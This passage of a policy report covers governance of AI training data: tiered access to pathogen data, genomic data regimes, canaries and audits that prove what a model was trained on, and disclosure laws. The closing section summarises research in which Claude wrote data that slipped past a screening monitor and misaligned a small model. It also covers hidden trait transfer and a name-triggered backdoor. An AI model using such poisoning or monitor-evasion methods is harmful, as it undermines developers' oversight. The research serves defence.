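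The losses were easy to reverse, however. Further training on the withheld proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures apply only if suitable data is already available. In general, people who have a model's weights and the missing material can supply that material through further training or while the model is running.

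These experiments have limits. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design. One family of viruses accounted for most of the measured loss, and some others showed almost none. The tests measure how well a model predicts protein properties, and no benchmark yet translates such scores into a risk of harm.

Even so, the results strengthen the argument for controlling data at its source. If restoring a capability costs less than $100 in computing, neither chip controls nor the developer's own filter will do much to stop it, and the remaining obstacle is getting the data. Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, and are encouraged that their models needed data from a particular viral family to predict that family well.

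### Five levels of pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling pathogen data before it reaches developers. Its "biosecurity data levels" sort the data by what a model could learn from it. A version of the proposal appeared in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026).

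| Level | Data, in outline | What a user would face |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data outside the other levels | No restrictions, though the holder may monitor use |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | A stated purpose, activity logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity and a hardware key |
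| 3 | Properties of viruses that infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of the particular use, inside a secure processing environment |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

Most biological data would stay open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's lead writers, estimates that 1 per cent would be restricted. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

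If a university laboratory planned to study a human virus to improve a vaccine, its lead scientist would classify the expected data before collecting any of it. A university or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientist could appeal to an independent body. Data at level 3 would go into a secure processing environment. A company that wanted to train a vaccine model on the data would have to prove its identity, sign an agreement and get its project approved. It would then train the model on computers inside the environment.

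Reviewers would check results for biological hazards as well as personal data before releasing them. The proposal would also keep the weights of models trained on highly hazardous material inside the environment. European health data permits require neither the biological hazard check nor the restriction on weights.

A new Pathogen Data Board would set the rules. Congress would create it as an independent body with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Bloomfield and colleagues do not want the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to fill this role, because a funder may be too lenient about work it pays for. They also want the rules to cover companies, whereas many existing American rules on risky biology apply only to institutions that take government grants.

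Many scientists support the general idea. In 2025, researchers met to mark 50 years since the Asilomar conference, where geneticists had discussed safety rules for their own field. More than 100 of the researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. They backed the principle rather than a specific framework, although Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes them as endorsing a framework. The five levels are one attempt to put the principle into practice.

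Other proposals apply tiers at later points. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would base access to a finished tool on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. *BioTIER* (2026) sorts the biological questions people ask general-purpose models. Developers would remove one class of content from pre-training, reserve another for verified scientists under institutional oversight, and leave the rest open. But *BioTIER* notes that nobody has yet systematically deployed user verification for this purpose.

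### Harm to research, old data and unclear lines

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, praises the proposal but suggests that it might have restricted much of the early research on the virus. Scientists were then urgently measuring how mutations changed the virus's behaviour, and the proposal's upper levels cover that kind of data.

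The outbreak exemption is a good answer once an outbreak is under way, but it is less helpful in the first weeks, when officials may still be deciding whether the outbreak is significant. It also covers only the pathogen causing the outbreak, while researchers facing a new virus would want data on its relatives. The Board could fix this by extending the exemption to related viruses or by approving vaccine researchers in advance.

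Delay is a more routine problem. NIH committees that review requests for human genetic data can take months, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are difficult or impossible to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues cite these delays and complaints as their reason for proposing deadlines and appeals. They also want Congress to fund a shared secure platform, since few small laboratories could afford one with enough computing power to train models.

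A second objection is that the dangerous data is already public. This is largely true for protein models, which is why Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding suitable sequences out of their estimates. As Axios points out, nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. The rules that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would leave existing data alone.

How much this leaves to control depends on which kind of data matters most. Sequence data records a virus's genetic makeup, and functional data records what the virus does in experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues expect functional data to matter more, because cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to predict a virus's behaviour reliably from its genes alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the levels would need revising if models could generalise well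 enough from such data.

In the protein experiments, models did not readily transfer what they learned from one viral family to another, so withholding a family's data can work. But the models learned to predict some effects of mutations without any functional data, and many sequences are already public, so controls at level 1 look weak. Controls at levels 3 and 4 are more promising. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Much of the most useful functional data probably doesn't exist yet.

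The hardest objection to answer is that it is difficult to decide which data to restrict. A list of named pathogens would be easy to apply, but it would restrict harmless data about those pathogens and miss hazardous data about others. Classifying data by the capability it could give a model is better targeted but harder. Lawfare lists this difficulty among the topics of an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield.

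Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American research policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague. Yet their own levels 1 to 4 cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties. They treat this wording as a first draft, and want the Board to replace it with specific viral families, types of measurement and quantities of data. Until it does, two committees could easily classify the same study differently. Experiments like those of Maiwald and colleagues could help the Board choose these specifics, because they measure what a model loses when a particular set of data is missing.

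The controls would also fail if other countries with advanced laboratories published the same measurements. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if all these countries adopt similar rules. They are optimistic that this will happen because, in their view, no country benefits from the spread of dangerous biological capabilities. That may be true, but governments have so far written their rules on biological data mainly to protect their own citizens and industries.

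### Two regimes for human genomes

A Chinese-style data exchange would be poorly suited to running these levels, because it has no duty to ask about a buyer's plans and sellers can bypass it. It could still serve as a checkpoint if the law required a specialist regulator's permit for every sale of such data. The exchange's operator would then only have to confirm that the permit existed. China's "important data" category could provide a legal basis, since Shanghai's guidelines already require a regulator's consent before data in that category changes hands.

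Research repositories are better suited because some, such as NIH's controlled-access repositories for human genomes, already review each user and project. In September, NIH (2025) set common security and operating standards for these repositories, and in December it proposed a wider policy for human data (NIH, 2025). The draft would require repositories to review requests before granting access, authenticate requesters and restrict sharing with countries of concern, including China. A site that only asks users to register would not count as controlled.

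The most unusual feature is that NIH's controls extend to trained models. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled data, including its weights, as a derivative of that data. Approved users may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users. They can't keep it after the project closes, but they can apply to renew the project if they need the model for longer.

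This gives NIH lasting control over data that a developer could otherwise keep using once it had a copy. The developer still has to return for permission after training, so NIH can refuse long after the model has learned everything in the dataset. This is better for safety than cutting off new data, because a developer that complies with the refusal loses the model as well as the data.

But the rule depends heavily on honest users. Someone who secretly kept a copy of the weights would be hard to catch, and the US Government Accountability Office has recommended that NIH monitor researchers' compliance more actively. NIH also calls the rule temporary, and in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked how developers could share such models without leaking people's data.

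China's rules on human genetic resources have different priorities. The aims of the 2019 regulation, quoted in *Balancing openness and control* (Thibaut, 2026), include safeguarding public health and national security. A 2024 amendment transferred responsibility from the science ministry to the National Health Commission. The 2023 implementing rules apply to anyone who collects, stores, uses or sends abroad China's human genetic resources. They cover gene and genome data but exclude clinical, imaging, protein and metabolic data. Large genomic datasets can also count as "important data", which is subject to further checks before export.

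| | China's human genetic resources regime | NIH's controlled-access system |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anyone handling the resources | Institutions NIH funds and users who accept its terms |
| Main concerns | National security, public health and foreign access | Participants' privacy and, increasingly, access by countries of concern |
| Trained models | Moving AI work based on health data abroad can trigger both data-export and AI rules | Shared only with approved users and given up when the project closes |
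| Data on pathogens | Outside the regime | Outside the controls |

Both systems are strictest when foreigners are involved. NIH bars institutions in countries of concern from its controlled data, and Chinese regulators keep what Thibaut calls "a veto point for the state" over international work. Nationality is a poor test for access to hazardous data, because a domestic user with a dangerous project would pass, though it may be a sensible one if the aim is to protect citizens' genomes or a national industry.

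China is now relaxing its rules for lower-risk work. The National Health Commission published draft rules in May 2026 that would confirm filings on the same day for international clinical trials in which no genetic information leaves China, according to a Chinese-language analysis by Gu, Zheng and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun. Thibaut sees a broader shift for lower-risk work from security approvals to review by ethics committees, while sensitive genomic data stays under strict control.

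American policy on pathogen data is moving away from the five levels. The NIH draft covers only human data, and it would remove non-human genomes from the agency's existing policy on sharing genomic data, leaving them under its general data-sharing policy. NIH collected comments on the draft until 18 March 2026 and published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). If the agency adopted the draft unchanged, its repositories would have to guard volunteers' genomes closely but would have no matching duty for measurements of dangerous viruses.

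NIH could apply its existing methods to pathogen data fairly quickly. It already has identity checks, access committees and a rule for trained models, but it would need biosecurity experts and secure computers large enough for training. Bloomfield and colleagues have doubts about funders acting as judges, but they would accept initial rules from NIH if Congress failed to act. Those rules would not cover privately funded laboratories. China's regime also covers companies, but its officials would need a new mandate to review data on viruses and a reason to examine Chinese users as carefully as foreign ones.

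Neither agency would have to control every route to a weapon. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats data governance as one part of prevention, alongside safeguards on AI models, screening of synthetic DNA orders and regulation of laboratories. Someone with a dangerous design would still have to make it, so restricting the data could be worthwhile even if some of it leaked.

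Research funders could start controlling hazardous data sooner than any new board could. New biological data is expensive, and whoever pays for it can set conditions before anyone releases it. Funders now mostly want wider use. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for life-science datasets, which the foundation wants to make broadly available. In October, NIH (2026) joined the Department of Energy and others in preparing data for AI models of human biology. Most of this data would probably belong at level 0, and opening it should help medicine. But a funder could require each project to classify its data before collecting it, and put the few hazardous datasets under controlled access from the start.

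## Checking what a model was trained on

A permit for a dangerous dataset, or a contract limiting its use, is hard to enforce unless someone can tell which models were trained on the data. A sale record doesn't show this. Suppose a developer buys 50,000 laboratory reports through a data exchange, under a licence that allows it to train a model to find new battery materials but not to train a general chatbot. The exchange's record would be the same whether the developer left the reports unused, trained a chatbot on them, or mixed them with data from a private vendor.

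An inspector can search the chatbot for traces of the reports, check the developer's records of the training run, or read what the law requires the developer to publish. Searching for traces requires access to the model. Checking a training run can also require the developer's data, code and saved weights, which few companies would willingly share.

### Canaries

A canary is a unique marker that a data holder places in a dataset to detect whether a model was later trained on it. Hausenloy and colleagues recommend canaries to producers of particularly dangerous data. An exchange could add them on behalf of its sellers.

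In the example, the exchange might choose six of the reports. For each one, it writes ten meaningless reference codes, picks one at random, adds it to the report and sells only that version. Later, an inspector gives the chatbot the text that comes before the code and measures the probability its model assigns to each of the ten codes. If the model was not trained on the reports, the code the exchange sold has a one in ten chance of scoring highest. The chance that this happens for all six reports is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. With *m* marked items and *K* equally likely variants of each, the chance is *K*⁻ᵐ.

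The multiplication is valid only if the exchange draws each code separately. If it used a single draw for all six reports, a model that wasn't trained on them could match every code with one lucky guess. A model may produce codes that start with a 7 more often than others, but this doesn't raise its chance of matching the codes sold if nothing in its training depended on the draw. The exchange therefore has to keep the codes secret from everyone but the buyer. It should also deposit a sealed record of the draw before the sale, so that nobody can accuse it of choosing the codes after seeing the model's answers.

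An inspector who tests many models must also allow for the number of tests. Across 1,000 models that were not trained on the data, the chance of at least one full match rises to about one in a thousand.

Few models will memorize every code, so a practical test would use more marked reports and accept a partial match. With 60 marked reports, a model that was not trained on them would match about six by chance, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching 20 or more. Matching only a third of the codes would therefore be about as strong evidence of training on the reports as matching six out of six.

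*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) recommends a test of this kind. To keep false accusations below 1 per cent, the true canary must rank in the top 1 per cent of all the strings the data's owner could have used. The canary should also be random-looking text that only a web crawler is likely to read. Otherwise people might discuss or repeat it elsewhere, and a model could learn about it without training on the protected data.

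How easily a canary can be detected depends on its design. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) trained medium-sized language models on 100 million tokens of marked text, with each marker repeated across many documents. The test was more powerful when the marker shifted the model's score further or when scores for unused markers varied less. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) tried less conspicuous markers and found only small advantages in detection. On its scale, a distinctive phrase scored 0.0110 and an unusual sentence structure scored 0.0065. Markers that are easier to detect may also be easier for a developer to notice.

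The inspector needs the secret list of codes and the probabilities that the model assigns to chosen text, but doesn't need any of the developer's own data. Many commercial services return only finished answers, so a regulator might have to require the developer to provide the probabilities.

Canaries have other practical limits. Developers routinely delete odd-looking or repeated text before training, which may remove the markers without any intent to deceive. A model can also learn from a report without retaining its reference code, so a failed match doesn't prove that the developer didn't use the report. A match shows that the model was trained on the marked copy, but the buyer might have leaked that copy to someone else. The exchange can partly solve this by using different codes for each buyer, so that a match identifies whose copy the developer used. Canaries can't help with data that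 the exchange sold before it began adding them, or with the much larger volume of data that never passes through an exchange.

### Statistical tests on unmarked data

If a dataset has no canaries, an inspector can look for the same signs of memorization in its ordinary records. The usual method is the membership inference attack, which some secure environments for health data already use. One record gives very weak evidence, but if the model predicts thousands of records slightly better than similar text from outside the dataset, the difference might be significant.

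This is a reasonable way to find a privacy leak, because the operator knows which records the model trained on. It is much weaker evidence in a dispute over whether the model was trained on a dataset at all. To estimate the test's false positive rate, someone would have to run it on models trained identically but without the disputed data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove* argues that outsiders cannot do this because they don't know the rest of the training set and can't afford to retrain a large model.

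The inspector has to use substitute reports for comparison, and these can mislead. If the laboratory reports date from 2022 and the comparison reports from 2025, the model may predict the older ones better only because its training data included more text from that period. Another laboratory may also have published similar results, in which case the model would predict the disputed reports well even if the developer had never bought them.

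Published error rates need careful reading for the same reason. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* sets its threshold to allow false accusations in 5 per cent or 1 per cent of cases, as is common in statistics. These rates are chosen when the test is designed, and they hold only if the marked text and the comparison text are alike in every other way. An inspector who arrives after training usually can't ensure this, unlike someone who plants canaries in advance.

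Even a true error rate of 1 per cent could be too high for regular inspections. Suppose a regulator tests 300 models, three of which were trained on a forbidden dataset, and the test correctly identifies two of those three. It would also wrongly flag about three of the other 297, so most of the accused developers would be innocent. The test could help a regulator decide where to look more closely, but it would be a poor basis for a fine.

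### Proving what went into a training run

Testing whether a model was trained on one dataset doesn't reveal what else the developer used. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives the example of a developer that trains first on data it scraped privately and then on the trust's data. The finished model would contain traces of the trust's data, but the trust would have to examine the training run to discover the earlier use of scraped data.

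Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call their solution "proof of training data". It is a procedure that lets a developer convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The auditor could simply repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Their procedure avoids most of that cost:

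1. Before training, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of each item of data. It combines these fingerprints with a short random number to make a "seed", which determines both the model's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
2. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment.
3. After training, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it.
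4. The auditor re-runs any suspicious stretch of training and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint.

The seed stops a developer from working backwards from a finished model to an innocent-looking dataset that would also have produced it. If the developer changes one character of one document, the seed changes, which changes the starting weights and the order of all the data.

The third step relies on short-term memory. If *L*(*d*, *W*) is the model's prediction error on an item *d* at checkpoint *W*, the auditor calculates:

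*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen items − *L*(*d*, *W*)

*M* is high when the model predicts the item better than it predicts comparable text. Choi and colleagues found that *M* jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the item, then gradually fades. A checkpoint that the developer invented won't show this pattern. The auditor needs to test only about 1 per cent of the data, which takes roughly 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original run. Re-running suspicious stretches of training takes more computation.

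Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, and on other models with up to a billion. When they joined checkpoints from two different runs to hide the second run's training data, the weights jumped at the join and the model had no memory of the data before it. Secret additions were harder to find. The researchers added 5 per cent undeclared computer code to one stretch of training and, in another trial, 50 per cent more ordinary text. The memory test missed both, because an auditor can't test for data that nobody has declared. But the weights had moved unusually far during that stretch, and re-running it exposed the addition.

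The procedure would miss a modest amount of data added to a few stretches of training. This matters for safety because restoring a protein model's withheld knowledge of viruses took less than $80 of further training. The procedure could therefore confirm the origin of nearly all of a model's data and still miss the part that made it dangerous. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training, so nobody can fingerprint that data beforehand.

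Re-running training is also imprecise because computers round the results of arithmetic. The order in which they add a long list of numbers therefore slightly changes the total, and different chips add in different orders. Repeating an honestly reported training run produces slightly different weights, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a small amount of undeclared data could go unnoticed.

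Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed this tolerance. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that makes different kinds of chip do arithmetic in the same order and round it the same way. They used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, and published all the data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and must get the same result, down to the last digit. If Gensyn had added a single undeclared document to a step, replaying that step would reveal it.

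Training took about a month on 48 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost around five times as much as it would have with standard software. No single computer could replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues hope that many volunteers will each check a few of its steps, which number about 85,000 at the model's main batch size. A document added at one step remains undetected until somebody replays that step, because all the later steps follow correctly from the altered weights.

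Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) calculate in *ReplayAudit* how much such spot checks miss. Their system is for a client that pays another company to fine-tune a model. The company seals its records and checkpoints when training ends, before the auditor draws the steps to replay. If the auditor replays 10 of 200 steps at random, its chance of catching at least one false step is 5 per cent if the run contains one, 23 per cent if it contains five and 41 per cent if it contains ten. A 90 per cent chance of catching a single false step would require replaying 180 of the 200 steps.

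Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by concentrating checks on steps with unusual training statistics. This cut the time needed for an equally reliable audit by 49 per cent in one test and 67 per cent in another when the company had secretly changed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The audit took 38 per cent longer when the company had secretly skipped steps, because those steps looked normal. The researchers also used their knowledge of the faults to set the number of checks, which a real auditor couldn't do.

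| | Choi and colleagues | Donaghy and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training they checked | Pre-training | Pre-training | Fine-tuning |
| Added cost | 1.3% of the computation, plus re-running | Training costs about five times as much | Training takes 13 to 50% longer on a model with seven billion weights, plus replay |
| What the auditor must see | Data, code and checkpoints | The same, all published | The same, for the chosen steps |
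| What the auditor must run it on | Hardware that can approximately reproduce the run | An ordinary computer | The same type of chip and software |
| What can escape | Small additions to a few stretches | Changes in steps that nobody replays | Changes in steps outside the sample |

Cheaper records give much weaker assurance. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that lists the documents used in each training step and a fingerprint of the resulting weights. An auditor can confirm that nobody altered the ledger afterwards, but not that the developer carried out the training it describes. The blockchain records that Chinese exchanges favour have the same weakness. Saved checkpoints are not enough on their own either. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a dishonest developer can forge the logs used in proof of learning, an earlier scheme, for less than honest training would cost. Choi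 and colleagues designed their seed partly to prevent such forgery.

Confidentiality may be a bigger obstacle than cost, since the auditor sees the developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Cryptography could eventually help. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets a developer prove how its model performs on the auditor's questions without revealing the weights. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of training, because the proof leaves out the training run. For the same reason, it can't show which data the developer used.

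The most practical contribution a data exchange could make would be to keep a fingerprint of every item it sells. An auditor could compare these with the fingerprints that a developer declares before training. The developer would also have to hand over the original files and its cleaning software, because removing even a stray space from a document changes its fingerprint. A trusted data space or secure processing environment could go further. Training already happens on the operator's machines, so the operator could rerun training steps without the developer having to send anything off its premises.

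None of these systems can detect a training run that the developer doesn't disclose. A developer could pass an audit and then fine-tune a copy of the model elsewhere. The auditor therefore has to compare the audited weights with those the developer uses, and needs some independent way to learn about other runs. Chip monitoring could reveal large runs, but probably not a fine-tuning run that costs a hundred dollars.

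### What developers must publish

Disclosure laws are much less demanding for everyone. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

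The template requires more detail about public data than about purchased data. A large developer must name the biggest public datasets it used and the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. It only has to confirm that it licensed data commercially from rights holders and state the type of content, such as text or images. It can describe other private datasets in general terms, including those from data intermediaries, unless they are publicly known. The developer in the example could therefore comply without naming the laboratory reports or the exchange that sold them.

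Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post on their websites a high-level summary of the data used to train any generative AI system released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. In the summary, they must name the datasets' sources or owners and disclose whether they bought or licensed any of the datasets, whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material, and whether they used synthetic data. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or the operation of aircraft, and systems developed for national security that are available only to federal bodies.

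These summaries can help an author decide whether to ask for payment, which was a large part of their purpose. A safety inspector would learn much less from them. A line such as "licensed scientific text" could cover both battery chemistry and nerve agents, and no outsider can check it against the training run. Chinese standards call for developers to keep records that identify each supplier and web page. These are more useful to an inspector, though the public can't read them.

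Hausenloy and colleagues propose a stronger duty that would require developers and vendors above a threshold to disclose the datasets themselves to a third-party evaluator. The evaluator could search the files for hazardous material and compare them with sellers' records. It would still have to trust the developer to hand over everything, unless it also used something like proof of training data. But a false declaration to a regulator can carry penalties, and employees who know the truth can report it. Those risks may deter a large company more effectively than any of the statistical tests.

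### Predicting what a dataset will do

An inspector who could see every item of training data, and knew that the list was complete, might still not know how the model would behave. *ReplayAudit* excludes harmful data that the developer has openly declared, because replaying the training would only confirm that the developer used it.

An inspector can recognise documents about viruses, so screening for subject matter works fairly well. Data that will make a model deceptive or hostile is harder to recognise. In one version of this problem, which researchers call emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

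Researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, which screens training data with automated monitors, tested whether such screening can catch data that makes a model misaligned (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*). They told Anthropic's model Claude to write such data for a small research model and let it practise against a monitor similar to the real ones. Given enough attempts, Claude produced data that passed the monitor and still misaligned the small model.

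Balcells Obeso and colleagues designed the contest to favour the attacker. An outsider wouldn't normally have a copy of the monitor, and the company has other defences besides screening. The researchers never deployed the misaligned models, and a small model may be easier to corrupt than a large one. Still, the result is a warning for any exchange that explains its refusals and lets sellers resubmit, because a patient seller could use the exchange's answers to learn how to evade its screening.

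In some cases a monitor would find nothing in the text. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same process can pass on misalignment. It works only if both models started from the same base model, so a record of which model wrote a synthetic dataset may be a better guide to this risk than the dataset's contents. Chinese standards already require developers to keep such a record for synthetic fine-tuning data.

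Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that a dataset's effect can also depend on what the developer mixes it with. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 harmless lists that the original model had written for other users. The copy trained on this mixture had a backdoor, answering in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it contained another name.

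Their explanation is that the first dataset leaves the model unable to tell whether the German habit belongs with the task or with the name, because every example contains both. Training mostly attaches the habit to the task, so it doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The added lists have the same task without the habit, and this leaves only the name to explain it. Clarke and colleagues express the idea in a simple statistical model. When the added data closely matches the original task, the share of the habit that appears in conversations with Michael is:

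*share* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *n*))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones, while *a* and *c* measure how hard it is to train the model to attach the habit to the task and to the name, respectively. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, the share is 3 per cent without clean data and 76 per cent with 100,000 clean examples, which is close to what they observed. The formula doesn't explain why a large enough set of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

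In a related experiment on misalignment, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with an instruction that openly asked for the cheating. Developers sometimes add such an instruction so that the model won't cheat without it. With that instruction, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When honest answers to similar tasks replaced four-fifths of the examples, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. With a normal instruction, the share of misaligned answers stayed near its original level, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

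These results come from small models, with four and eight billion weights, and from data the researchers designed for the purpose. Clarke and colleagues haven't tested pre-training or the full retraining of larger models. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned data, and in the German experiment general instructions had no such effect. But developers often combine similar datasets from several suppliers.

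This is a serious problem for anyone who inspects datasets one at a time. An exchange examines a product when the seller lists it, without knowing what other data the buyer will add. China's official quality test, which trains a standard model on the dataset and measures the result, is better than reading a sample but would have the same limitation. A model trained only on the lists for Michael would have answered in English and passed.

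The obvious remedy is to test the whole mixture, but only the developer has it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict failures before training from the data, the model that will learn from it, and the situation in which the model will be tested. Editing real post-training data based on these predictions often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether the models behaved better in practice. An exchange couldn't make such a forecast without knowing the buyer's model and the rest of the buyer's data. Until forecasts improve, the developer also has to test the trained model, including with prompts that resemble each of its data sources.
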